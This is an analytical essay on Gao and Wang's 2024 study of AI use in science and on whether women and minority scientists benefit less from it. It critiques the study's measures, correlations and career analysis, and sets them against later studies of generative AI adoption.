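# Dashun Wang's findings on demographic disparities in who benefits from AI in science

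## The 2024 study and how it measured AI use in science

In *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research* (2024), Gao and Wang found that disciplines with larger shares of women or Black scientists score lower on measures of AI use and of potential benefit from AI. They also found that scientists who take up AI research tend to produce a larger share of highly cited papers afterwards, and that this increase is smaller for women and for underrepresented minorities (defined in the study as Black, Hispanic or Latino, Native American or Alaska Native, and Pacific Islander scientists).

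A discipline can have a low score and many women in it without any of those women gaining less from AI than their male colleagues, so the comparison of disciplines cannot replace the comparison of people. Both results use the same method to judge from a paper's title and abstract whether it involves AI, and many of their weaknesses come from that method.

Dashun Wang trained as a physicist and is a professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, where he directs the Center for Science of Science and Innovation. On his faculty page, Kellogg School of Management's *Dashun Wang*, he describes the science of science as "a quest to turn scientific methods and curiosities upon science itself". This often means treating papers, citations and careers as data. Jian Gao was a research assistant professor at the same center when the paper appeared in October 2024; HKU's *Prof. GAO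 Jian* now lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong.

Gao and Wang took their papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of about 200 million documents that Microsoft has since retired. According to the study's preprint, *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023), they kept the 74.6 million journal papers, conference papers, books and book chapters from 1960 to 2019 that had an English title and abstract. The database sorts these into 19 disciplines, such as biology, and 292 narrower fields, such as machine learning. When a paper fitted several, they used the best match. They also used 7.1 million patents that the US Patent and Trademark Office granted between 1976 and 2019. They took the demographic make-up of the disciplines from a government survey of people with US doctorates, and used university syllabi to measure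 AI teaching.

### The direct AI use score

The direct AI use score is meant to measure how often a discipline's papers mention AI, with more weight given to the terms that matter most in AI research. Gao and Wang started with the papers that the database classifies as machine learning, artificial intelligence, computer vision, natural language processing or pattern recognition. They extracted two- and three-word phrases from the titles and abstracts of these papers, kept those that matched the database's own list of AI concepts, and removed generic ones by hand. The remaining phrases, such as "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network", are the AI n-grams.

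They then made two lists of frequencies. One gives the number of times each AI n-gram appears per AI paper, counting all AI papers from 1960 up to the year in question. The other gives the number of times the same n-gram appears per paper in, say, biology, counting only that year's biology papers. To get biology's score, multiply the two numbers for each n-gram and add up the products, an operation that mathematicians call a dot product:

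direct AI use score = Σ (fᵢ × aᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the frequency of n-gram i in the discipline's papers and aᵢ is its frequency in AI papers.

To illustrate the weighting with invented numbers, if "deep learning" appears 0.30 times per AI paper and 0.02 times per biology paper, it adds 0.006 to biology's score. If "random forest" (an older technique that combines many decision trees) appears 0.05 times per AI paper and 0.04 times per biology paper, it adds 0.002. Biologists in this example write about random forests twice as often as deep learning, but random forests add only a third as much because AI researchers write about them less. A phrase like "cell membrane" adds nothing.

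Computer science's score rose from 0.5% in 2000 to 1.3% in 2019. The score is a sum of products, not the share of papers that used AI, so it is useful only for comparing disciplines or years. Gao and Wang also calculated scores with every n-gram weighted equally, and these correlated highly with the originals, so the weighting seems to have little effect.

Scores rose sharply after 2015 in many disciplines. To see how much of this came from new techniques, Gao and Wang recalculated the 2019 scores using the 2015 list of AI n-grams and their 2015 weights. The actual 2019 scores were higher than the recalculated ones by 22% on average and by 37% in computer science. These percentages compare two versions of the 2019 score, but Northwestern University's press release, *Northwestern study measures benefits of AI in research, reveals potential disparities* (2024), presents them as increases from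 2015 to 2019. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024), published by Wang's own school, uses the more accurate phrase "compared with a hypothetical control".

### The potential AI benefit score

AI might be able to do much of the work in a discipline even if researchers there haven't noticed yet. To estimate this potential, Gao and Wang borrowed an idea from labor economics, where researchers estimate which jobs a technology may affect by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of what workers do. They replaced the job descriptions with the titles of scientific papers.

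Software picks out each verb in a title together with its object. The title "Using Bayesian networks to analyze medical data", for instance, yields "use network" and "analyze data". Pairs from the titles of AI papers and AI patents stand for what AI can do, and Gao and Wang averaged the two sources so that papers and patents count equally. Pairs from a discipline's own titles stand for what its researchers do. "Predict structure" turns up on both sides for biology, while "inhibit proliferation" is more or less the biologists' own. The frequencies this time are shares of all pairs, with a discount for pairs that are common everywhere, and the formula has a divisor:

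potential AI benefit score = Σ (tⱼ × cⱼ) ÷ Σ (cⱼ × cⱼ)

Here tⱼ is pair j's share of the discipline's tasks and cⱼ is its share of AI's capabilities. The formula multiplies the two shares for each pair, adds up the products, and divides the total by the result of comparing AI research with itself.

Suppose AI's capabilities were 50% "recognize pattern", 30% "predict structure" and 20% "analyze data", and biology's tasks were 20% "predict structure", 10% "analyze data" and 70% things AI cannot do. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the denominator is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so biology scores about 0.21. A discipline with exactly AI's mix of tasks would score 1.

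The potential score measures how closely a field's paper titles resemble AI titles. Treating that resemblance as a sign that the field will benefit from AI is a debatable assumption. The score is also somewhat circular. Once biologists adopt machine learning, they start writing titles about extracting features and detecting objects, so AI use that has already happened raises biology's potential score. Across the 292 fields, rankings on the two scores correlate at 0.891 (1 would be a perfect match). Gao and Wang reasonably take this as a sign that the measures are consistent, but it also suggests that the potential score adds less independent information than its name implies.

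They do offer one encouraging case. The subfield "biological system" ranked seventh in potential benefit among all fields outside computer science, and the database assigns it the paper on AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that *Science* named its 2021 breakthrough of the year.

Gao and Wang called the scores direct and potential AI "impact" in the preprint, then renamed them "use" and "potential benefits" in the published paper. "Use" is the better word for the direct score because it doesn't measure an effect.

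### The citation premium

Gao and Wang used citations to look for evidence that AI use is associated with some kind of reward. They defined a hit paper as one in the top 5% by citations among papers of the same field and year, then compared the hit rates of papers that mention at least one AI n-gram and papers that mention none. The AI-mentioning papers had a higher hit rate in 18 of 19 disciplines. On average, with every discipline weighted equally, their hit rate was 1.816 times that of the other papers (95% confidence interval 1.547 to 2.086). Because 5% of all papers are hits by definition, this means roughly nine hits per hundred AI-mentioning papers and five per hundred others.

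Papers that mention AI also drew a slightly larger share of their citations from outside their discipline. This result is much weaker, with an average ratio of 1.069 and a ratio above 1 in only 11 of the 19 disciplines. Northwestern University described both patterns as holding "regardless of discipline", a stronger claim than the one in the paper.

The premium looks larger where AI is rarer. Across fields, the hit rate of AI-mentioning papers falls as the direct AI use score rises (r = -0.378), and Gao and Wang suggest that disciplines which seem distant from AI may have a lot to gain from it. Part of this pattern could be arithmetic. If 80% of a field's papers mention AI, their hit rate cannot exceed 6.25% even if they include every hit, whereas in a field where 2% mention AI there is effectively no ceiling. This limit matters only in fields close to AI, so it probably does not explain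 the whole correlation, but it is a reason not to use the correlation to predict what philosophers would gain by taking up machine learning.

The bigger problem is that AI use may not cause the citation premium. Comparing papers within the same field and year accounts for differences in age and in the field's citation habits, but little else. Better-funded or more ambitious teams may adopt AI sooner and may also draw more citations whatever methods they use. About a third of AI papers outside computer science are written jointly by computer scientists and specialists in the subject, so both communities might cite them. AI was also a fashionable topic in the late 2010s, which may have drawn citations. Gao and Wang acknowledge in the preprint's supplement that the premium "is a correlation and does not imply causality".

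The correlation between using AI and being cited more seems solid. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and used a language model rather than a list of terms to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of the citation gap comes from the larger number of papers; dividing the two figures gives roughly 1.6 times as many citations per paper. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also reports that AI use is associated with more citations in both the short and the long term, but the association depends heavily on how researchers integrate AI into their work.

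### What the measures miss

A paper may mention AI without using it. To see how often this happens, Gao and Wang read 100 randomly chosen papers that contain an AI n-gram. Fourteen belonged to the five AI fields, 69 applied AI to something else, and 17 were false positives, for a precision of about 0.83. With a sample of 100, the true figure could easily be 0.07 higher or lower.

To check how many AI papers their method missed, Gao and Wang took 100 papers that the preprint server arXiv files under its AI categories and counted how many it would catch. They report a recall of about 0.87, although their own counts (55 papers in the five AI fields, 33 more with an AI n-gram, 12 missed) give 0.88. The test is limited because people who write for an AI category have every reason to put AI terms in the abstract. The method would miss a paper by an ecologist who used a neural network to count birds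 in photographs and mentioned it only in the methods section, and nobody knows how many such papers there are. Gao and Wang would have preferred to search full texts, but had no systematic collection of them.

Gao and Wang also do not break down the errors by discipline, which matters because their study compares disciplines. The 30 most frequent AI n-grams of 2019 include "facial expression" and "term memory". "Term memory" is presumably a fragment of "long short-term memory", a type of neural network, but psychologists were writing about short-term memory long before that network existed. Some of psychology's direct AI use score may therefore have nothing to do with AI. Gao and Wang acknowledge the general problem that the same n-gram can mean different things in different contexts.

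Finally, the data stop at the end of 2019, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. "AI" in this study mostly means techniques for classifying, predicting and recognizing things, which a scientist had to learn or find a collaborator for. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, requires much less expertise. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of language-model use in 1,121,912 preprints and papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Running Gao and Wang's method on newer papers would not fully capture the use of generative AI. A chemist who uses a chatbot to debug her code, for example, has no reason to mention it in the abstract. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* points out that uses of AI that affect productivity, communication and style can't be measured systematically from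 publication records.

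## Differences between disciplines by their share of women and minority scientists

The direct AI use score and the potential AI benefit score describe disciplines, so Gao and Wang also needed data on who works in each discipline to find out who might benefit. They used the 2017 Survey of Doctorate Recipients, a US government survey of people with US research doctorates in science, engineering or health. Its summary statistics break down employed doctorate holders living in the United States by field of doctorate, sex, and race or ethnicity. The government estimated from its sample that this population was about 815,000 people.

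In the preprint's supplement, Gao and Wang explain that they used survey data rather than software that guesses an author's gender or race from their name, because such software is often inaccurate, for example with East Asian names. They matched the survey's 31 fields by hand to 15 of the 19 disciplines in their publication data and calculated the share of women and of underrepresented minorities (URM) in each. Then they checked whether disciplines with larger shares had lower scores.

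Disciplines with larger shares of women or minority scientists tended to have lower values on both scores. The table lists each correlation (r) next to the figure from the April 2023 preprint. An r of -1 would be a perfect downward line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Correlation between | r, published | 95% interval | P | r, preprint | P, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women and direct AI use score | -0.555 | -0.831 to -0.059 | 0.032 | -0.495 | 0.060 |
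| Share of women and potential AI benefit score | -0.593 | -0.848 to -0.116 | 0.020 | -0.555 | 0.032 |
| Share of URM and direct AI use score | -0.734 | -0.906 to -0.355 | 0.002 | -0.627 | 0.012 |
| Share of URM and potential AI benefit score | -0.711 | -0.897 to -0.312 | 0.003 | -0.667 | 0.007 |

The correlation between the share of women and direct AI use was not statistically significant at the conventional threshold (P below 0.05) in the preprint, but it is in the published version. Both versions use the same 2017 survey but measure AI differently. In the April 2023 preprint, Gao and Wang searched for AI n-grams only in the titles of 87.6 million papers. For the published version, they searched the titles and abstracts of 74.6 million. The fuller measure strengthened all four correlations, which is mildly reassuring. Still, whether the correlation between the share of women and direct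 AI use counts as significant depends on how AI is measured.

The four findings are also not independent, because they all use the same 15 disciplines and the two AI scores rank research fields in nearly the same order. The shares of women and of URM scientists may rise together too, as they do in Kellogg Insight's example. In sociology, about half of the researchers with PhDs are women and 16% belong to underrepresented groups. Its "current benefits" from AI (the direct AI use score) are roughly half those of physics, where men, white people and Asian people make up much more of the field. Comparisons like this can't show whether the share of women or the share of minorities tracks the score more closely.

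The correlations for underrepresented minority (URM) scientists are stronger than those for women, but they are based on small differences between disciplines. In the published plots, the URM share ranges from roughly 8% to 16%, while the share of women ranges from about 20% to over 60%.

### Group averages

Gao and Wang also turned the discipline scores into an average for each group:

group average = Σ (n_d × s_d) ÷ Σ n_d

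Here s_d is the score of discipline d and n_d is the number of the group's members in it. Each woman gets the score of her discipline, and the average for women is the mean of these scores.

In an invented example, discipline A has a direct AI use score of 1.0% and employs 20 women and 80 men, while discipline B scores 0.1% and employs 60 women and 40 men. The average for women is (20 × 1.0 + 60 × 0.1) ÷ 80 = 0.325%, and for men it is (80 × 1.0 + 40 × 0.1) ÷ 120 = 0.70%. Men's average is more than twice women's. Because the calculation gives women and men in the same discipline the same score, the whole gap comes from which disciplines they work in, and the calculation cannot show whether their AI use differs within a discipline.

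Suppose women in both disciplines use AI more than their male colleagues. In A, the women's papers score 1.20% and the men's 0.95%, and in B, the women's score 0.12% and the men's 0.07%. If everyone writes the same number of papers, the disciplines still score 1.0% and 0.1%, so the method still gives 0.325% for women and 0.70% for men. It would give the same results if the women never used AI and the men accounted for each discipline's entire score. The correlations can't detect these differences either, because they use the same discipline scores. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual differences from group data the ecological fallacy.

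The published abstract avoids this mistake by referring to "disciplines with higher proportions of women or Black scientists". The results section is less precise and concludes that "On average, women and URM researchers benefit less from AI", which is defensible only if "benefit" means working in a discipline with a high AI score. In *Quantifying the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, a short undated policy summary, Wang goes further and writes that women and URM scientists "benefit substantially less from AI". The demographic plots in that summary are two correlations across disciplines. A policymaker would naturally take the sentence to mean that a woman in a chemistry department benefits less from AI than a man in the same department, which the correlations cannot show. Gao and Wang also studied individual careers, using name-based inference, but that is separate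 evidence with its own problems.

The weighting of the averages is also not entirely clear. According to the caption, each discipline's score is weighted by the "share" of men or women in it. This could mean headcounts, as in the formula above, or the percentage of the discipline that is male or female, which would give a tiny discipline as much influence as a huge one. In the example, the two methods agree because A and B both have 100 people. If B had 600 women and 400 men, headcount weighting would give women 0.13% and men 0.25%, while percentage weighting would still give 0.325% and 0.70%.

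### "78% and 86% less"

Gao and Wang write that the score for Black scientists "is 78% and 86% less than that of white" scientists, for direct use and potential benefit respectively. Read literally, this means the average Black scientist works in a discipline with about a fifth of the AI use and a seventh of the potential benefit of the average white scientist's discipline. It seems much more likely that they meant 78% and 86% *of* the white average, which would make the gaps 22% and 14%.

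A weighted average can't fall below the score of the lowest discipline. Direct AI use scores differ by as much as a factor of a hundred between disciplines, so this limit alone doesn't rule out the literal reading, but Black scientists would have to be concentrated in the lowest-scoring disciplines. Even if every Black scientist were a sociologist and every white scientist a physicist, the gap in direct use would be only about 50%.

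To produce a 78% gap, Black scientists would have to be about a fifth as likely as white scientists to work in the disciplines that contribute most to the white average. Figures for 2023 from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which runs the survey, show much smaller differences. In its *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by field of doctorate*, 22% of Black doctorate holders and 27% of white ones have their doctorate in the biological, agricultural or environmental life sciences. For the physical and earth sciences, the totals in that table and the counts in NCSES's *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by broad field of doctorate* work out to 10% of Black doctorate holders and 17% of white ones. Computer science and engineering may be more uneven than physics or biology, but they would have to be extremely uneven to lower the average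 that far.

Potential benefit scores vary less between disciplines than direct use scores do, so the gap in potential benefit should be smaller. This also supports reading the gaps as 22% for direct use and 14% for potential benefit, rather than 78% and 86%, which would make the gap in potential benefit larger.

This inference has not been checked by recalculation. Kellogg CSSI, the website of Wang's research center, offers the data and code behind the plots for download, and rerunning the code should settle the matter. Until then, it would be wise not to quote the 78% and 86% as gaps, because if the inference is right, that would overstate the gap in direct use by a factor of 3.5 and the gap in potential benefit by a factor of 6.

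### Fifteen data points

Because the data cover only 15 disciplines, the correlation between a discipline's share of women and its direct AI use is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from -0.831 to -0.059, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very strongly negative to close to zero.

Because the correlations include so few disciplines, a single unusual one, such as computer science, can affect them a lot. Computer science has the highest direct AI use score, partly because the five fields that Gao and Wang used to define AI are all branches of it. Men also hold most of its doctorates. It counts as much as biology in the correlations, although according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by selected demographic characteristics*, only 36,350 of 908,700 employed doctorate holders were in computer and information sciences in 2023, compared with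 235,050 in the life sciences. The plots use a logarithmic scale for the scores, which limits the influence of computer science but doesn't remove it.

When Gao and Wang compared AI teaching with AI use across disciplines, they repeated the analysis without computer science, mathematics and engineering, and the correlation fell from 0.694 to 0.493 and was no longer significant. They report no such check for the demographic correlations. With 12 disciplines left, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.576 in either direction to reach P < 0.05. The correlation of -0.555 between the share of women and direct AI use would therefore not be significant even if removing the three disciplines left it unchanged. Both URM correlations could weaken somewhat and still be significant.

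Another weakness is that the AI scores come from papers by authors all over the world, while the demographic shares cover only US residents. Gao and Wang nevertheless defend the survey partly on the grounds that its participants live and work in many countries. If the share of women among chemists is different in China or Germany, the chemistry data point is in the wrong place for the papers it represents. The mismatch is worse for URM, since it is an American category that makes little sense for authors elsewhere.

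Even within the United States, the people surveyed differ somewhat from those who write the papers. The survey records the field of someone's doctorate, so a physicist who now builds language models at a company counts towards physics. Many doctorate holders outside universities rarely publish. The mismatch is probably serious in medicine, because physicians write a large part of the literature and most of them have an MD and no research doctorate. NCSES's 2023 figures include only 44,000 employed people with doctorates in health fields. The data point for medicine may therefore reflect the make-up of public health or nursing research more than that of clinical medicine.

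Art, business, geology and history are missing from the plots. The survey isn't designed to cover art, business or history. It does cover the earth sciences, so geology is presumably missing because Gao and Wang assigned each survey field only to the discipline it matched most closely, and that was never geology. Philosophy appears in the plots even though the survey covers only science, engineering and health, which suggests that its point represents a small neighboring field rather than philosophy departments in general. Adding the four missing disciplines could noticeably raise or lower the correlations, which are based on 15 disciplines.

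### What the comparison adds

Gao and Wang reasonably call their results "somewhat expected", since men tend to dominate technical fields. They did not test whether the pattern is specific to AI. A score built from the names of programming languages or statistical methods might show the same pattern. If it did, the finding would be that women and minority scientists are less common in computational disciplines, which was known long before deep learning.

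Disciplines with many women score low on both AI use and potential AI benefit. Low use but high potential would have suggested that researchers in these disciplines were neglecting a tool that suits their work. The low potential scores are only weak evidence that AI has less to offer these disciplines, because the measure of potential is somewhat circular.

Gao and Wang argue that as AI does more to speed up science, the long-standing imbalance in who works in which discipline may make existing disparities worse. This argument holds only if AI-heavy disciplines gain more than others, which the scores do not measure. Their own citation data tentatively suggest the opposite, since the citation premium appears larger where AI is rarer.

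## Differences between individual scientists in what AI use brings them

Researchers have to follow individual scientists to find out whether women gain less from AI than men in the same field. Gao and Wang did this in the last note of the supplement to their June 2024 preprint, and reported the result in one sentence of the published article.

### Hit rates before and after the first AI paper

Gao and Wang started with authors who had published at least ten papers between 2000 and 2019 and whose first and last papers were at least five years apart. They used two programs, nomquamgender and demographicx, to guess these authors' gender and race from their names, and excluded anyone without a confident guess. They counted anyone with at least three AI papers as an AI researcher, so a biologist with three AI papers out of eighty would qualify. They treated each researcher's first AI paper as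 the start of their work on AI.

They then compared these authors' hit rates before and after their first AI paper. On average, the hit rate rose right after that paper, but less for women than for men, and less for URM authors than for non-URM authors.

How much less is unclear, because the text gives only plotted curves, without hit rates, the number of authors in each group or significance tests. In the supplement, Gao and Wang call their career results "preliminary evidence" and a question for further research, but in the published article they write of "unequal career effects", which sounds much firmer.

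They also don't say whether the rise in women's hit rate is smaller in percentage points or in proportion. If men's hit rate went from 8% to 12% and women's from 6% to 9%, men would gain four points and women three, but both rates would have grown by half. Whether women "profit less" in this invented example depends on the comparison.

### Other explanations for the smaller rise

Everyone in the analysis adopted AI, so without a matched group of similar scientists who didn't, nobody can tell how much hit rates would have risen anyway. Scientists often adopt a new method when they change jobs, win a grant or join a bigger team, and any of these can bring more citations. If men benefit more from these changes than women, their hit rates would diverge even if AI contributed nothing.

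The gap could also come from how much people use AI after they start. Suppose an ordinary paper has a 5% chance of becoming a hit and an AI paper has a 9% chance, whoever writes it. If AI papers then make up half of men's output and a quarter of women's, men will have a hit rate of 7% and women 6%. Women's hit rate will have risen half as much as men's, even though each AI paper helps women and men equally. Such a gap in use would need a different remedy from a gap in return. Gao and Wang could have checked for this by comparing men's and women's AI papers, but they report no such comparison.

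The requirement of three AI papers excludes people who tried AI once or twice and gave up, which could bias the result in either direction. If women whose first AI paper went unnoticed give up more often than men in the same position, the remaining women are the more successful ones, and the true gap is larger than the curves show. If men give up more often, the true gap is smaller.

The evidence that women's papers draw fewer citations, with or without AI, is weaker than it looks. Huang, Gates and colleagues (2019), in *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, found that men publish 13.2 papers over a career and women 9.6, and that men receive 30% more citations. Because men publish about 38% more papers, the number of papers could account for the entire difference in citations.

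A narrower version of the idea is more promising. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) found that the more surprising a paper is, or the better it anticipates later research, the further women's citations over the next two years fall behind men's. If scientists' first AI papers are unusual for their field, women would gain fewer citations from them for reasons unrelated to AI. But the study found no such penalty for surprising combinations of concepts, and applying machine learning to ecology is arguably one.

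Differences between fields don't easily explain the gap. A paper counts as a hit relative to other papers from its own field and year, so working in a field with few citations doesn't alone put women at a disadvantage. The citation premium also appears larger in fields where AI is rarer, which tend to have more women. On that basis, women's hit rates should have risen more than men's.

Topics within a field and co-authors could still matter. If men find computer scientists to collaborate with more easily than women do, and papers with such co-authors draw extra citations, men's hit rates would rise more, and women's disadvantage would lie in access to collaborators. Gao and Wang don't report an analysis that holds co-authors or topics constant.

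### Guessing gender and race from names

The survey statistics that Gao and Wang used for disciplines don't identify individual authors, so they had to rely on names instead for the career analysis, despite their doubts about the method.

Random errors in classifying gender would probably hide a gap rather than create one. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a true gap of 2 percentage points, and software that misclassifies 20% of each, then each labeled group is 80% one gender and 20% the other, and the measured gap shrinks to 1.2 points. Keeping only confident guesses reduces such errors but changes the sample. Chinese names in Latin letters often give little clue to gender, so this filter will have excluded many Chinese authors, and the result for women may be weak evidence about women in Chinese science.

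Race is harder to infer from names. Many Black Americans share both first names and surnames with white Americans, so software that uses only the name will either classify them as white or make no confident classification. The authors it does identify as Black may more often have African names and work in Africa. The publication database covers the whole world, so "Hispanic" names belong to scientists in Madrid and Buenos Aires as well as Los Angeles.

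The URM result may therefore partly reflect differences between countries. A smaller rise in citations among authors with Spanish or African names could be due to research budgets in Latin America or Nigeria, and would then be weak evidence about minority scientists at American universities. The URM group also differs from the one in the discipline-level comparison, because the race analysis kept only authors whom the software identified as white, Asian, Black or Hispanic, with no separate category for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. This result deserves the least confidence of the individual-level findings.

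### Who leads a field

Gao and Wang also tested whether scientists who collaborate with AI researchers are more likely to lead their field. They defined leaders as the top 5% of researchers in a field, first by number of papers and then by number of hit papers. They counted anyone who publishes mostly in computer science as an AI researcher, whether or not that person works on AI. Scientists with such co-authors were more likely to be leaders, and the pattern was stronger for men and for white researchers. The pattern also appeared under a stricter definition of AI researchers as people with at least three AI papers who write mostly about AI. The text gives no effect sizes for this test either.

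This is weaker evidence than the before-and-after comparison, because people who write many papers have many co-authors. If every paper had a 5% chance of including a computer scientist, someone with 10 papers would have a 40% chance of having worked with at least one, and someone with 100 papers would have a 99% chance. Prolific scientists would therefore be more likely to have worked with computer scientists even if they gained nothing from it.

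Counting papers also favors men from the outset. *Vicious circles of gender bias, lower positions, and lower performance* (Van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2017) found women "vastly underrepresented" among the most productive of 47,000 researchers in Sweden. Huang and colleagues found hardly any gender difference in yearly output, which suggests that men's higher career totals come mostly from longer careers. But *Survivors in science* (2025), a study of scientists with long careers, found that men's lifetime output in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine was 1.24 times women's, and that the difference in yearly output was also statistically significant.

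Whatever the cause, fewer women than men start out close to the top 5%. Any advantage that helps people enter that group will therefore bring in more men than women, even if it raises everyone's output by the same percentage.

### Careers of scientists who adopt AI

In their 2026 *Nature* study of the natural sciences, Hao and colleagues also followed the careers of 2.28 million scientists who started out as junior, meaning they had not yet been the last author of a paper (the position that usually marks the project leader). Those who used AI became leaders after 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 years for the rest. AI users were also more likely to become leaders at all and less likely to leave academia.

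Part of this may be an artifact, since people who leave science early have less time to publish an AI paper. The difference in the chance of becoming a leader is also statistically uncertain in several disciplines. Hao and colleagues found that the advantages in output and citations remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, a check that Gao and Wang did not make. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

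Their main results don't distinguish scientists by gender or race, so they support the idea that AI use and career success go together but don't show whether the benefit is unequal. One of their findings suggests how it could be. Teams that used AI had 1.99 junior scientists on average, compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the number of established scientists fell much less. If women and minority scientists are more common among junior staff, they would lose more of the positions in which people train as scientists. Gao and Wang's curves would not show this loss because they cover only people who already have ten papers.

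### Who uses generative AI

Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Research Tools*, surveyed 816 published researchers about large language models between November 2023 and April 2024. About 81% had used one in their research. Non-white researchers reported using them more often than white researchers did, averaging 2.68 against 2.06 on a scale from never to very frequently. They also rated the benefits higher, at 3.14 against 2.67 out of 5. Non-native English speakers used the models more for editing.

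Women and non-binary researchers, whom Liao and colleagues grouped together, found such use less acceptable than men did (3.24 against 3.60 out of 5), but their own use wasn't significantly lower.

On race, this looks like the reverse of Gao and Wang's finding, but the two are hard to compare. "Non-white" includes Asian researchers, whom Gao and Wang don't count as URM, and the survey gives no separate results for Black or Hispanic researchers. Liao and colleagues also tested one characteristic at a time, so some of the racial difference may be a difference in seniority. Non-white respondents tended to have less research experience, and the least experienced respondents overall rated the benefits higher than the most experienced did. Liao and colleagues emailed more than 107,000 authors and analyzed answers from fewer than 1% of them, and 79% of the respondents who gave their gender were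 men.

In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program* (2025), women reported using generative AI for programming somewhat less often than men (p = 0.02), though the overall test for gender, which included non-binary respondents, was not significant (p = 0.07). *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workers in general, found that women were 4.3 percentage points less likely to use generative AI at work. It also mentions newer data from late 2025 with much smaller differences, which may mean that women simply started later and the gap is temporary.

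None of these surveys measures what a woman gets out of AI once she uses it.

### Who gains from generative AI

Tang and colleagues (2025) counted preprints on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), a repository for the social sciences, law and the humanities, before and after the release of ChatGPT. According to Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), who describe the study in *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, men's productivity grew 6.4% more than women's. Gao and Wang's result for women points in the same direction. But Tang and colleagues didn't identify who used ChatGPT, so the figure combines differences in how much men and women used it with differences in how much they gained from using it.

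If 60% of men and 40% of women use ChatGPT, and every user writes 30% more papers, men's output rises by 18% and women's by 12%. That difference is about the size of the gap that Tang and colleagues found, even though every user in this example benefits equally. But it requires a large difference in use. A gap in use of 4.3 percentage points, like the one among European workers, would produce a difference in output growth of only about 1.3 points. Men may have used ChatGPT more intensively or gained more from it, or something else may have changed in the same period.

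Filimonovic and colleagues tried to measure what researchers gain from using AI. They started from 65 words and word stems typical of AI-written text, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and kept those whose use had at least tripled between 2022 and 2024. They counted authors in the social sciences and psychology as AI users if the share of these words in their titles and abstracts rose after ChatGPT's release. They then matched 8,120 users to 24,360 non-users with similar earlier publications, career length, gender, field and type of country, and compared changes in output. Users' output rose by 15% relative to non-users in 2023 and by 36% in 2024. The average impact factor of the journals they published in, a measure based on citations, rose by 2% in 2024.

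Filimonovic and colleagues found "comparable" gains for women and men, and larger gains for early-career researchers and for those in countries whose languages are very different from English, such as China and Japan. They don't break the results down by race, and they too inferred gender from names.

The 36% may be too high, because the method may classify people as users partly because they published a lot. Only about a tenth of authors counted as users before matching, so the telltale words must be fairly rare, and someone with ten papers after ChatGPT has more chances to use one than someone with a single paper. This problem should affect women and men about equally, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the overall figure. That comparison is the most direct evidence so far on whether women benefit less from generative AI, and it counts against Gao and Wang's result.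 It doesn't refute that result, because it concerns different tools, fields and outcomes. For example, women could write as many additional papers as men and still produce fewer hit papers.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to focusing on race. The researchers analyzed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts rewritten by a language model, and dated each author's adoption to their first paper with signs of such help. Compared with similar authors who had not adopted language models, adopters increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN.

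Kusumegi and colleagues grouped authors by the ethnicity of their names and the location of their institutions to see whether language models help people who write in a second language. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43.0% and 89.3%, depending on the repository. Authors with what the study calls Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. The main results include no breakdown by gender.

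Language probably explains much of this difference, but the study can't isolate its effect. bioRxiv was the only repository where authors with Asian names in English-speaking countries gained significantly less than those in Asia, though many of the former presumably grew up speaking English. Timing is also a problem because an author "adopts" by submitting a paper, so adoption tends to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues say that they can't establish causation.

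Their results show that a new AI tool can narrow a gap, a possibility that Gao and Wang's warning about inequality hardly allows for. But the group that gained most was Asian, which the URM category excludes. Neither this study nor the survey by Liao and colleagues gives separate results for Black or Hispanic scientists, so Gao and Wang's finding about them remains weakly supported and largely untested.

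More papers may not bring more recognition, either. Among manuscripts that Kusumegi and colleagues classed as AI-assisted, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, while the opposite was true of other manuscripts. They worry that reviewers who can no longer judge work by its writing will rely on the author's reputation and institution instead, which would favor scientists who are already well known and at prestigious institutions. *Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) makes a related argument about countries, that generative AI may make it easier to turn existing research into a publishable English manuscript but doesn't directly give anyone data, funding, contacts or a reputation.

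## The warning about inequality and the policy recommendations

Gao and Wang argue that scientists are increasingly using AI and that women and underrepresented minorities benefit less from it. They warn that AI may therefore widen existing gaps between these groups and other scientists.

The publication data are good evidence that AI use has spread across science. AI terms became much more common after 2015 in many disciplines, and the studies of generative AI suggest that the spread has continued. The evidence that women and minority scientists benefit less from AI is weaker. The correlations show that these scientists tend to work in disciplines that use less AI. The career analysis comes closer to showing that they gain less from using it, but Gao and Wang call that analysis preliminary. Gao and Wang present the effect on inequality as a forecast, writing that AI "may exacerbate existing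 disparities in science".

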